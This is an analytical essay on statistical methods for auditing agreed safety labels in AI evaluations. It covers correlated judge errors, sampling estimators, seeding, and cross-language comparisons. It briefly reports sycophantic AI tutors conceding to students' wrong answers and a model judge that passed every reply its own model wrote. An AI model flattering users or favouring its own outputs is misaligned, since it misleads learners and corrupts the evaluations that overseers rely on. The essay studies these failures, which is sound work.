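In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on three tasks about what can be inferred from short texts. Many people had already labelled each item, so the researchers could compare the models with the full spread of human answers as well as with a single correct one. When they counted only whether each model was right or wrong, the models were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes.

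A standard formula from survey statistics shows how so many judges can be worth so little. If the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation ρ, then:

independent votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.48, 32 judges are worth about two independent votes. Adding more judges hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.48, or about 2.1.

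The models were not much better at reproducing the range of human opinion. Their combined labels matched the spread of human answers about as well as labels from two to four people chosen at random. Even a much larger panel of similar models would match it less well than four people would, according to the estimated limit. So if the reference label is the whole distribution of judgements, a large panel of models is a poor substitute for the ten annotators that BabelSafe used.

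These tasks have little to do with harm, but Li and colleagues also tested a different panel of models on 1,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. They expressed the variety of the models' errors as an equivalent number of people, which was 2.8 for toxicity and 4.2 to 6.5 for the inference tasks. The panels differed, so the subject may not explain the lower figure, but the result does not suggest that models make more varied mistakes when they judge harmful language.

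Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models chosen for their differences. This increased the variety of errors by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy. The removed models were among the six most accurate, while their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. For reopening agreed labels, a second model with different weaknesses may therefore be more useful than one that scores higher but resembles the first.

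Models can also give the same wrong answer. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,500 questions about images, each with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer in 64% to 74% of cases. After the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure was 26% to 27%.

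Those percentages do not apply directly to a choice between safe and unsafe, where two judges who are both wrong must give the same answer. But they do mean that agreement between models is weak evidence that a human label is wrong. On 134 of the questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which was not the one marked correct. Degtiarev and colleagues treat these questions as candidates for human review, because either the answer key or the models could be mistaken.

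The grant study leaves the same question open. All three of its language models differed from the human reference label on 3.8% of the 651 sampled statements (about 25), compared with an expected 0.2% if their errors had been independent. Koomullil treats these cases as evidence that the models share errors, and many of them probably are shared model errors. But the group would also include any statement that all three readers mislabelled and all three models labelled correctly. Rereading the 25 would take little time and could separate shared human errors from shared model errors.

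A model may also miss the same problems that people miss. For example, a model trained on little text in a dialect may be no better at interpreting its slang than the two annotators are. It then labels the output safe too, and nobody reopens it.

### Finding errors without learning their rate

A model can show that particular labels were wrong, but the number it finds does not reveal how many remain. In the invented example of 1,000 outputs, two annotators agreed that 900 were safe, and 18 of those were in fact unsafe. Suppose that every output sent back for review receives the correct label and that a judge raises 26 false alarms among the 900. The results then depend on the trigger:

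| What researchers reopen | Agreed-safe outputs reopened | Unsafe outputs found | Unsafe outputs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only disagreements | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Also the outputs flagged by a judge with different blind spots | 38 | 12 | 6 |
| Also the outputs flagged by a judge with similar blind spots | 29 | 3 | 15 |
| Every output | 900 | 18 | 0 |

With the judge that has different blind spots, reviewing 38 more outputs raises the reported unsafe rate from 8.5% to 9.7%, much closer to the true rate of 10.3%. With the other judge, the reported rate rises only to 8.8%.

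Researchers who used the second judge would find three unsafe outputs among the 29 it flagged. They would find the same result whether the annotators had missed only those three or had also missed 15 others that the judge failed to flag. The confirmed share of flags, 3 out of 29, measures how often the judge was right when it flagged an output, but not how often it failed to flag an unsafe one.

Applying that share to the whole pool would be equally wrong. Three out of 29 is about 10%, but only 2% of the 900 agreed-safe outputs are unsafe. The judge selects outputs that look suspicious, so a higher share of them should be unsafe than in the whole pool.

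The 932 JudiBench labels reopened because the model disagreed would not give an error rate for the agreed labels, even if He and colleagues had published the result of every vote, because no one rechecked the other 22,855, where the model chose the same label as both annotators. *JuICE* has the same limitation and describes its errors as a conservative set that does not cover every error in each response. Its annotators came mostly from universities, and all but one of the 14 from Bangladesh were men. The dataset leaves out any error that two annotators and both models overlooked.

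A judge can also distort comparisons between languages, because it may find most of the missed harm in English but little of it in Hausa. It would then correct the English safety rate more than the Hausa one, and Hausa could look safer simply because the judge understood it less well. To estimate how much harm the judge missed in each language, researchers would have to reread a random sample of the outputs it did not flag.

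## Auditing a random sample of agreed labels: a benchmark of AI tutors

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) reread a random sample of agreed labels and published the result. Their benchmark tests whether an AI tutor keeps correcting a student who pushes back. In one dialogue, a student claims that the only solution to x² = 9 is x = 3. The tutor explains that every number whose square is 9 is a solution, and the student then appeals to complex analysis, where mathematicians sometimes choose a single root. The tutor fails if it now accepts the student's answer, because the question was about ordinary algebra. In other dialogues, the student cites class notes or begs not to be told they are wrong.

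Kasneci and Kasneci treat these failures as unsafe because students trust a tutor and rarely check what it tells them. Most safety evaluations define "unsafe" more narrowly.

Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the first labels, and people only reviewed labels afterwards. The results therefore show what this pair of models missed. Two human annotators could do better or worse, but the auditing method would be the same.

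### Failures among the agreed passes

The same two models also served as the tutor and produced 4,529 usable replies. The judges gave different labels to 530 of these. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 and found 520 failures. They also drew a random sample of 100 replies on which the judges agreed. Two were unusable because of technical problems, and Kasneci and Kasneci changed 10 of the other 98 from pass to failure.

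To find out what those ten imply, we need the size of the agreed-pass pool. The paper's final count is 639 failures. Subtracting the 520 from the disagreements and the 10 from the audit leaves 109 that both judges had failed, and the rest follows:

| The two judges | Replies |
|---|---|
| Both failed the reply | 109 |
| Disagreed, and reviewers found a failure | 520 |
| Disagreed, and reviewers found a pass | 10 |
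| Both passed the reply | 3,890 |
| Total | 4,529 |

Kasneci and Kasneci describe the 98 replies in one place as agreements of any kind and in another as agreed passes. If they sampled from all the agreements, about 95 of the 98 would have been passes. The error share would then be 10.5% instead of 10.2%, so the ambiguity hardly matters.

A rate of 10.2% implies that the pool of 3,890 contained about 397 failures, with a 95% interval of 219 to 691. The audit corrected ten of them, leaving about 387 uncorrected. Adding the 397 to the 629 failures that the judges and the review of disagreements had found gives an overall failure rate of 22.7%, with an interval of about 19% to 29%. On this estimate, the two judges would have both passed nearly two in five of all failures.

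Kasneci and Kasneci replaced the ten wrong labels in their data, which raised the rate from 13.9% to the published 14.1%. They did not extrapolate to the replies they had not reread, although each audited reply represents about 40 in the pool. They do warn that the disagreement rate understates how uncertain the labels are.

Capture-recapture would have predicted only about 23 shared misses, compared with the audit's 397. The GPT-5.2 judge marked 120 replies as failures and the Claude judge marked 634. The other totals imply that both failed 115 (in six cases for different reasons), that only GPT-5.2 failed 5 and that only Claude failed 519, so the formula gives 5 × 519 / 115. The GPT-5.2 judge almost never caught a failure that the Claude judge had passed, so the two together caught little more than the Claude judge alone. The GPT-5.2 judge also passed every reply that GPT-5.2 had written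 as a tutor.

The estimate of 397 depends on the reviewers' standard. Kasneci and Kasneci designed the benchmark and sided with the stricter judge in nearly all the disagreements. Readers can disagree about whether a reply that mixes correction with reassurance is being kind or giving in, and they accept that some borderline cases remain ambiguous. A more lenient reviewer might have overturned fewer than ten passes. Even three overturned passes out of 98 would imply about 120 failures in the pool, more than the number of failures the two judges had agreed on.

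### The audit estimator

The calculation for the tutors works for any evaluation that adjudicates only disagreements:

estimated unsafe rate = (unsafe outputs found after adjudication + pool size × audited error share) / all outputs

After adjudication, the invented example of 1,000 outputs has 85 labelled unsafe and 900 that both annotators marked safe. If researchers audit a random 100 of the 900 and find two unsafe, they estimate the unsafe rate as (85 + 900 × 2%) / 1,000, or 10.3%. This matches the true rate because 18 of the 900 are unsafe, so a random sample of 100 contains two on average.

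Two errors are very few to base an estimate on. The usual margin of error for a share gives a range of −0.7% to 4.7%, which is impossible at the lower end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed share p in a sample of n, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

Two errors in 100 give about 0.6% to 7.0%, or 5 to 63 hidden unsafe outputs among the 900. The unsafe rate is then between about 9.0% and 14.8%. Another random sample from the same pool could easily have contained one error or four:

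| Errors in 100 audited | Hidden unsafe outputs | Estimated unsafe rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.4% | 8.7% to 13.4% |
| 2 | 18 | 10.3% | 9.0% to 14.8% |
| 4 | 36 | 12.1% | 9.9% to 17.4% |

All three intervals contain the true rate and exclude the reported 8.5%, so a small audit can show that a published rate is too low without showing by how much.

Lawyers use the same design when they search large collections for documents relevant to a case. They draw a random sample from the documents that the search set aside as irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that turns out to be relevant. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a court that accepted such a test as a reasonable and proportionate way to check what agreed keywords had missed.

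The estimator assumes that all 85 outputs labelled unsafe are unsafe. If ten of them were really safe, the estimate would be one percentage point too high. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes a related problem in which lawyers who sample only the discarded documents can overestimate the share of relevant documents they found. It recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. For safety labels, that means also auditing some outputs that both annotators marked unsafe and some that the adjudicator decided.

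### What finding no errors shows

An audit can find no unsafe outputs even when the pool contains some. If 3% of a large pool were unsafe, a random sample of 100 would contain no unsafe outputs about 5% of the time (0.97^100). Finding none in 100 therefore gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3% on the unsafe rate. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the sample size. For 0 of 40, it gives 7.5%, while the exact calculation gives 7.2%.

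In the invented example, finding no unsafe outputs in an audit of 100 would still allow for up to 27 hidden unsafe outputs and an unsafe rate of up to 11.2%. If 18 of the 900 outputs were unsafe, about one in eight such audits would find none of them.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero of this kind for a dataset of product descriptions. The labels record whether a description supports a claimed fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The software that generated each description also labelled it, and 21 judges (seven language models with three prompts each) then voted on the same question. The researchers accepted 11,310 labels without human review because the majority vote matched the original label. An expert then audited 100 labels on which all 21 judges agreed and overturned none.

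The unanimous group contains about 4,600 labels, so up to about 136 of them could still be wrong. Scarinci and colleagues caution that finding zero errors in the sample does not amount to a measured accuracy of 100%. But their interval for the finished dataset's accuracy, 96.7% to 99.0%, treats the unanimous labels as free of errors. Allowing for 136 errors among them would lower the bottom of that interval to about 95.7%.

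Unanimity among the 21 judges was also weaker evidence than it sounds. Their errors overlapped so much that Scarinci and colleagues estimate the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Judging whether a title mentions the colour silver is also much easier than judging whether an answer is harmful, so we can infer little about agreed safety labels from a zero in this dataset.

### Errors of the wrong kind

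A low error rate in an audit of agreed labels may have nothing to do with missed harm. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked the 1,507 tasks of CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities. They wanted to know whether each task's description, patch and program versions all referred to the same defect. One language model labelled every task twice, in separate rounds, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the rounds differed. Reviewers then checked 90 of the 1,400 agreed labels:

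| Agreed label | Tasks | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed version still contains a defect that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Other inconsistencies | 117 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 90 | 2 |

Two of the 90 audited labels were wrong, a rate of 2.2%. Ding and Wu's weighted estimate is 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400. In both errors, the model had reported an inconsistency that did not exist, so the 0.85% consists entirely of false alarms.

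The first row, where both rounds had found nothing wrong, corresponds to the agreed-safe pool. Reviewers read 40 of those 1,134 tasks and found no errors. With a sample that small, both rounds could still have missed problems in up to 82 tasks, which is a lot compared with the 338 inconsistent tasks that Ding and Wu report. The 0.85% alone does not show this, nor does it show the limits Ding and Wu acknowledge, which are that the small sample limits the evidence about missed inconsistencies and that their bound does not allow for mistakes by the reviewers.

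The same could happen with safety labels. If researchers audit agreed-safe and agreed-unsafe outputs together and publish one error rate, readers cannot tell whether the errors make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so the two groups need separate error rates.

### Weighting an uneven sample

Ding and Wu deliberately reviewed a larger share of some groups than of others. This is stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the pool into groups (strata) and draw a random sample from each. To get an error rate for the whole pool, they weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the pool:

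pool error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the pool × errors found / labels audited in that group)

For CyberGym, only one group had errors, so the weighted rate is (149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.85%. The unweighted rate of 2.2% is too high because that group made up 28% of the sample but only 11% of the tasks. In SynthAVE, the expert overturned 12 of the 300 labels on which the judges were divided. The unweighted rate is 12 of 400, or 3.0%, but divided votes made up 75% of the sample and only 59% of the pool, so the weighted rate is 2.4%.

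The obvious agreed-safe outputs to oversample are those that look suspicious, which a language model can identify, much as one did when He and colleagues reopened agreed labels. In the earlier example, a judge that tended to miss different problems from the annotators flagged 38 of the 900 outputs, 12 of them unsafe, and missed six unsafe outputs among the other 862. If researchers had time to read 100 outputs, they could read the 38 flagged ones and a random sample of 62 from the rest. They would find all 12 unsafe outputs in the first group and probably none in the second.

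Without weights, 12 errors in 100 readings would give an estimate of 108 unsafe outputs in a pool that contains 18. The weighted estimate is 12 + 862 × 0 / 62 = 12. Its 95% interval runs from 12 to 62, because finding no unsafe outputs in 62 readings from the unflagged group is compatible with up to 50 in that group. A simple random sample with two errors gave an interval of 5 to 63. Oversampling found ten more unsafe outputs and raised the lower bound, but it hardly lowered the upper bound because most of the pool is as uncertain as before.

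Uneven sampling helps more when the risk scores are good and the pool is very large. Social media companies use it to estimate how often people see content that breaks the rules. Meta's *Prevalence metric* describes sampling more heavily where violations are more common, which narrows the published range. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, use a model's scores to concentrate the labelling budget on widely seen and risky content, and a language model labels the sampled items. Every item must have a known chance of selection, however small, so that the sampled items can be weighted. A sampled unsafe output that had a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 outputs, and one that had a 1-in-2 chance counts as two.

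If researchers don't know each response's chance of being selected, they can't correct for how the sample was chosen. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) measures how often models disclose that they are AI, and a judge's predictions partly determined which responses people checked. The paper therefore presents its unweighted error rates as a test of assumptions, not as estimates for all responses.

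### What the auditor should and should not see

An auditor who knows that two people have already marked an output safe may defer to them. *Before You Continue* (2026) measured something similar. It tests whether assistants notice that a request breaks a safety rule about time, such as a minimum wait. An annotator auditing the labels first recorded their own without seeing the existing one, then saw it and clicked to agree or disagree. On 75 of 360 items, the annotator clicked "agree" on a label that contradicted their own first one.

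Some of the 75 may have been genuine changes of mind, and others careless clicks. Either way, an audit that recorded only the second step would have shown far fewer errors. *Before You Continue* excludes those clicks from its statistics.

SynthAVE used two auditors. The first saw the majority label and overturned 12 of 400. The second saw neither that label nor the first auditor's decision, and overturned five. Deference to the majority label would have produced the opposite pattern. However, the figures are hard to reconcile, because the two auditors reportedly agreed on 395 of the 400 labels, in which case the second should have overturned at least seven.

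Labels are easy to hide from a reviewer, and the resulting audit can greatly change a study's counts. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used a model to find regulated kinds of data in published research, then had a reviewer check a sample without seeing the model's labels or reasons. Based on that audit, it multiplied one of its main counts by 0.415.

Hiding the labels does not help much if the auditor can guess them. An auditor who knows that both annotators marked every output safe will expect to find almost nothing, and people miss more targets when they expect few. It is better to mix in outputs that the annotators disputed or marked unsafe, so that the auditor sees harmful outputs often enough to stay alert and cannot tell which ones both annotators marked safe.

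Auditors also need to see whatever the first two annotators could not. An auditor who read the same truncated text as Wang and Sang's annotators would have confirmed every label that was wrong because of the missing text, and the audit would have produced a low error rate with a reasonable-looking interval. That interval would account only for random variation in which labels were sampled, not for errors the auditor overlooked.

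If an auditor recognises only half of the hidden unsafe outputs, the estimated number is half the true one on average, whatever the sample size. In the invented example, that would give an estimate of 9.4% instead of 10.3%. So the choice of auditor should depend on the likely causes of shared misses. If annotators read translations, the auditor should read the original. If two students labelled medical advice, the auditor should be a doctor or pharmacist, and if neither annotator knew a dialect, the auditor should speak it.

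Ding and Wu's reviewers had this kind of advantage because they could check the source code and later changes to it and, where necessary, run the program. One of the two wrong labels arose because the model relied on an incomplete patch, although the program version supplied with the task already contained the rest of the fix. Two reviewers also read each sampled task independently, which guards against one person's mistakes.

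### Seeding known unsafe outputs

Researchers can seed the pool with outputs they already know to be unsafe, instead of searching it for misses. The annotators must not be able to recognise the seeded items, and the items should go through the whole procedure, including adjudication. The share that both annotators mark safe then directly measures the shared false negative rate for that kind of harm.

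Seeding makes efficient use of reading time because every seeded item is unsafe. If both annotators missed the same 9 of 50 seeded items, the 95% interval for the shared false negative rate would be about 10% to 31%. The audit that found two errors in 100 outputs gives a range of about 6% to 43% for the same rate.

Researchers can also use the result to correct a published rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a standard correction for model judges, which works equally well for a pair of people. It needs the procedure's sensitivity (the share of unsafe outputs that it labels unsafe) and its specificity (the share of safe outputs that it labels safe):

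true unsafe rate = (reported unsafe rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, the procedure found 85 of 103 unsafe outputs, a sensitivity of 82.5%, and marked no safe outputs as unsafe. Dividing the measured unsafe rate of 8.5% by 0.825 gives a corrected rate of 10.3%.

Seeding works only if the seeded items are as hard to recognise as the unsafe outputs that occur naturally. Suppose the researchers seed 50 plain instructions for making weapons, and the annotators catch 49. Dividing the observed rate of 8.5% by 0.98 gives a corrected rate of 8.7%, even though the same annotators are missing 18 unsafe outputs that weren't seeded, perhaps insults in a dialect they don't know. Seeding measures sensitivity only to the kinds of harm that the researchers thought to include, and they can't deliberately include harm that they don't recognise themselves.

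*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a related tool, a "golden set" of items that subject experts have labelled, which Pinterest uses to test other labelling decisions. Pinterest chooses items by a sampling method that widens the set's coverage, which helps with the same weakness, but the set will still lack new slang and new ways of disguising a request until somebody adds them.

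Results from one model's outputs may not apply to another's. If harmful content in the second model's outputs is buried in longer answers, annotators will miss more of it, and a correction based on the first model will be too small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one set of error rates between models without justification. It also asks researchers to state which sources of random variation an interval covers.

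Seeds can also change the annotators' behaviour. Adding 50 unsafe outputs to the 1,000 raises the unsafe share from 10.3% to 14.6%, and annotators who see harm more often tend to miss less of it. This improves the labels, but the sensitivity measured with seeds may be too high for an evaluation without them. An audit of the agreed-safe pool avoids both problems, since it samples the labels that the annotators gave to the harms that actually occurred. Seeding is more useful as an early warning, because it can reveal a weakness before the labelling is finished.

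### How many outputs to audit

The sample size depends on how precise the false omission rate must be. For a target margin of d on either side of a rate p, the approximate number is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

A small pool needs fewer, because the sample then covers much of it:

| Margin on the false omission rate | Rate near 2%, very large pool | Rate near 2%, pool of 900 | Rate near 10%, very large pool |
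|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 190 | 160 | 860 |
| ±1 point | 750 | 410 | 3,500 |
| ±0.5 points | 3,000 | 690 | 13,800 |

In a large pool, halving the margin of error takes four times as many readings. Kasneci and Kasneci's sample of 98 replies, with an error rate near 10%, gave a margin of about six percentage points. That was narrow enough to show that the published failure rate was much too low, but too wide to distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 28%.

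The models that look safest need the largest audits. The second invented model had a reported unsafe rate of 1.0%, with 980 outputs in its agreed-safe pool. If an audit of 100 of those outputs found two errors, the model's true unsafe rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 7.9%. Legal reviewers face the same problem with very large collections. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains three relevant ones, which puts the elusion rate between 0.06% and 0.81%. Even this narrow range covers anywhere from 60 to 810 missed documents.

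Comparing languages requires even more audited labels. The SynthAVE expert audited 100 labels in each of four languages and overturned one in French and five in Italian. Scarinci and colleagues do not treat this as a real difference, and estimate that distinguishing the languages' rates would take at least 1,000 audited labels in each.

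## Comparing safety rates between languages: RedVox and a ten-language government test

RedVox, a speech-model benchmark, has 50 human-labelled outputs in each language, far short of 1,000. Comparing languages also assumes that annotators miss about the same share of unsafe outputs in each, and 50 outputs per language are too few to test that reliably.

### Fifty outputs per language in RedVox

In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Some requests sought help with crimes, drugs, weapons or self-harm, and others invited the model to agree with a stereotype. GPT-5.5, a language model, labelled each response safe, controversial or unsafe. It labelled 5.1% of English responses unsafe, compared with 10.0% of responses in the other languages.

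To check the judge, the team drew 250 responses at random, 50 per language. Two native speakers independently labelled each set of 50, and a third rater settled their disagreements. The table shows the agreement between the two raters and between the judge and the final human labels. The two-label columns count controversial responses as unsafe. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and macro F1 is the average F1 over both labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

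| Language | Raters' AC1, three labels | Raters' AC1, two labels | Judge's macro F1, two labels | Judged unsafe | Judged unsafe or controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 5% | 15% |
| German | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 9% | 21% |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 11% | 21% |
| French | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 10% | 22% |
| Italian | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 9% | 23% |

By the agreement figures, two careful readers usually chose the same safety label, so the judge was not tested against one person's idiosyncratic judgments. With 50 responses, one more disagreement lowers AC1 by about 0.03, so the figures don't support fine distinctions between languages, and the English, German and Spanish pairs were about equally consistent.

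The French pair stands out when there are two labels. Its AC1 of 0.96 corresponds to one disagreement, while the Spanish pair's 0.69 corresponds to about nine. But the French AC1 drops to 0.66 with three labels, below the Italian pair's. The French raters almost always agreed on which responses were safe, but often disagreed on whether the others were controversial or unsafe.

A language with higher agreement can also have more shared misses, because AC1 is calculated from the raters' labels alone. Suppose that 10 of 50 responses in each of two languages are unsafe, and that only disagreements go to a third rater. In the first language, both raters find the same six unsafe responses and miss the same four. They agree perfectly, so the third rater reviews nothing and the final labels miss 40% of the unsafe responses. In the second, each rater misses a different two. AC1 is lower, at 0.89,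 but the third rater reviews all four missed responses and can correct their labels.

An audit of the RedVox sample could not settle the matter either. The published agreement figures imply that no language had more than about 40 responses that both raters marked safe. Even if someone reread all 40 and found none unsafe, up to 7.2% of agreed-safe responses in that language could still be unsafe, which is more than the five-point gap between English and the other languages.

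OpenAI's moderation filter stopped the judge from scoring about 300 of more than 62,000 responses, so Savoldi and colleagues read 50 of them, found them all safe and labelled the whole group safe. If the 50 were a random sample, at most about 15 of the 300 could be unsafe, too few to change the results much. A similar check of responses that two people had marked safe would have given a false omission rate.

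Differences in the mix of requests, as well as labelling errors, make these languages hard to compare. Half of the participants did not consent to the release of their recordings, so the published results use a smaller dataset in which the mix varies by language. Requests involving stereotypes make up 37% of the Spanish set but 21% of the French set, and they drew more controversial responses than requests for dangerous help did.

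### The joint test in ten languages

RedVox's published rates come from a model's labels, and people checked a sample. In a test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, people decided the final labels. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute and its counterparts from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

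The full set had 699 prompts, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Some languages used only part of the set. A third model and human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. When their labels differed, the published rate used the human label. On average across languages, 85.1% of one tested model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most non-English rates were slightly below the English ones, and all were within about 10 to 15% of them.

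The number of annotators varied by language. Farsi and Telugu each had one person label all the responses. The Cantonese chapter also refers to a single annotator, while the Korean team had four reviewers, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their own minds on a second reading. The chapters on French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Malay and Mandarin do not give a number. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. They mention spot checks, but not how the checkers chose responses or how many labels they changed.

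With one annotator, there are no human disagreements to adjudicate, and the judge serves as the second reader. Annotators had to explain their label when it differed from the judge's. If the annotator and the judge both marked an unsafe response safe, the error went through, as it would have with two human annotators, unless a spot check caught it.

The judge and the human annotators differed by more than 5% in six of the ten languages:

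| Language | Judge and human labels differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

These figures seem to combine disagreements about safety with disagreements about refusals. The French team reports that its human and judge labels matched 97% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, but less often on whether it was a refusal. So 8.3% is probably not the judge's error rate on safety in French.

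The Japanese team published enough detail to separate the two questions. Its tables cover 400 responses from each model to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property:

| Japanese responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human label unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Judge also said unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Judge said acceptable | 40 | 19 |
| Judge alone said unacceptable | 0 | 0 |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 responses that people found unacceptable, or 53%. Its labels alone would have put Model 1's unacceptable rate at 10.3% instead of 20.3%, and Model 2's at 2.8% instead of 7.5%. Across the ten languages, the most common reason for a disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

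The zeros in the last row are less reassuring than they look because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's labels and the name of the model. They agreed with all 52 of the judge's "unacceptable" labels. The judge may have been right every time, or the annotators may have deferred to it. Deferring to "acceptable" labels would be worse for the safety rate, because an annotator who saw one might read less carefully. The Japanese team recommends hiding the judge's labels and the model's name from annotators in future tests.

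Annotators in different languages also applied different standards. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer gave enough detail to act on. Another response explained how to make fake videos of a public figure but carried a warning, so the guidelines allowed it. The Cantonese annotator accepted it but questioned the rule. A second annotator who followed the same guidelines would have accepted it too.

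Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and non-English labels to real differences in what the models wrote. That supports the general finding, but up to a fifth of the mismatches may come from the annotators instead. The analysis also covers only mismatched labels, so it cannot detect harmful answers that annotators marked safe in both languages.

Surprisingly, English responses on privacy were rated acceptable less often than those in other languages. The gap with the best language was about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The models may have protected privacy less well in English, or the English annotators may have been stricter or better at noticing answers that began with a warning and then helped. Having bilingual annotators relabel a sample of responses in both languages would help distinguish these explanations.

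A language's rate can also include responses written in another language. In English, one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts. Many Telugu responses counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. The published rate for such a language partly measures how well the model understands and writes it.

### How unequal misses reverse a ranking

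In an invented example, annotators label 1,000 outputs in each of two languages. Language A has 100 unsafe outputs and language B has 120, so the model is safer in A. Nobody marks a safe output unsafe, and the adjudicator settles every disagreement correctly. The labelling differs only in that both annotators miss 5% of the unsafe outputs in A and 30% in B.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
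| Truly unsafe | 100 | 120 |
| Shared false negative rate | 5% | 30% |
| Missed by both annotators | 5 | 36 |
| Labelled unsafe | 95 | 84 |
| Reported unsafe rate | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| True unsafe rate | 10.0% | 12.0% |

The reported rates make B look safer. Better adjudication would not help, because it was already perfect. The ranking reverses once the annotators in B jointly miss more than about 21% of its 120 unsafe outputs, because they then find fewer than the 95 found in A.

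More generally, if there are no false alarms, B wrongly looks safer when:

(share of unsafe outputs found in B) / (share found in A) < (true unsafe rate in A) / (true unsafe rate in B)

When the true rates are closer, a smaller difference in misses can reverse their order. If B had 105 unsafe outputs instead of 120, a shared false negative rate of 10% would be enough.

If the judge's only errors in RedVox were missed unsafe responses, English would be as unsafe as the other languages only if the judge had missed about half of the unsafe responses in English and none in the others. That seems unlikely, since it matched the human labels best in English. But false alarms alone could produce the gap if the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of safe responses in the other languages and none in English. Much smaller errors could reverse the order of German, Italian, French and Spanish, whose unsafe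 rates range from 9% to 11%.

Imperfect labels can still support a comparison if the errors are similar on both sides. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of harmful requests and left the rest in English. In their pilot, replacing one judge with another raised the overall unsafe rate for one model's responses from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the estimated effect of translating the harmful part only changed from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. The judges may have differed over how much detail makes an answer unsafe, but Zhou and colleagues did not establish why they disagreed. When different people label each language, as in the joint test, there is less reason to expect errors to cancel out.

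### Correcting each language separately

Researchers who know how often a labelling procedure makes mistakes can work back to the true rate. The formula used earlier for seeded outputs is known in epidemiology as the Rogan–Gladen correction. It starts from the two ways in which an output can be labelled unsafe:

reported unsafe rate = sensitivity × true unsafe rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true unsafe rate)

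The first term covers unsafe outputs that the procedure catches, and the second covers safe outputs that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives the correction. When there are no false alarms, the true rate is the reported rate divided by the sensitivity.

In the invented example, specificity is 100% in both languages, while sensitivity is 95% in A and 70% in B. The corrected rates are 9.5% / 0.95 = 10% for A and 8.4% / 0.70 = 12% for B, which restores the right order.

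Suppose the researchers pool the two languages to estimate sensitivity. The annotators and adjudicator found 179 of 220 unsafe outputs, or 81.4%. Dividing both reported rates by 0.814 gives 11.7% for A and 10.3% for B. The average of the two languages is now correct, at 11%, but each language's rate is wrong. B still looks safer, and the gap has grown from 1.1 to about 1.4 points.

A pooled correction cannot repair a reversed ranking, because it applies the same formula to every language. As long as the procedure does better than chance, a higher reported rate always gives a higher corrected rate. The correction works well only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in every language. In that case the ranking was already right, and the correction restores the size of the differences, which the errors had multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1.

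The joint test suggests that error rates may differ between languages. In the Japanese tables, the judge missed more than half of the responses that people found unacceptable and never marked an acceptable response as unacceptable. In Kiswahili, it marked some responses as unacceptable that people had accepted. Applying the Japanese correction to Kiswahili would raise the estimated share of unacceptable responses, which might need to be lowered instead.

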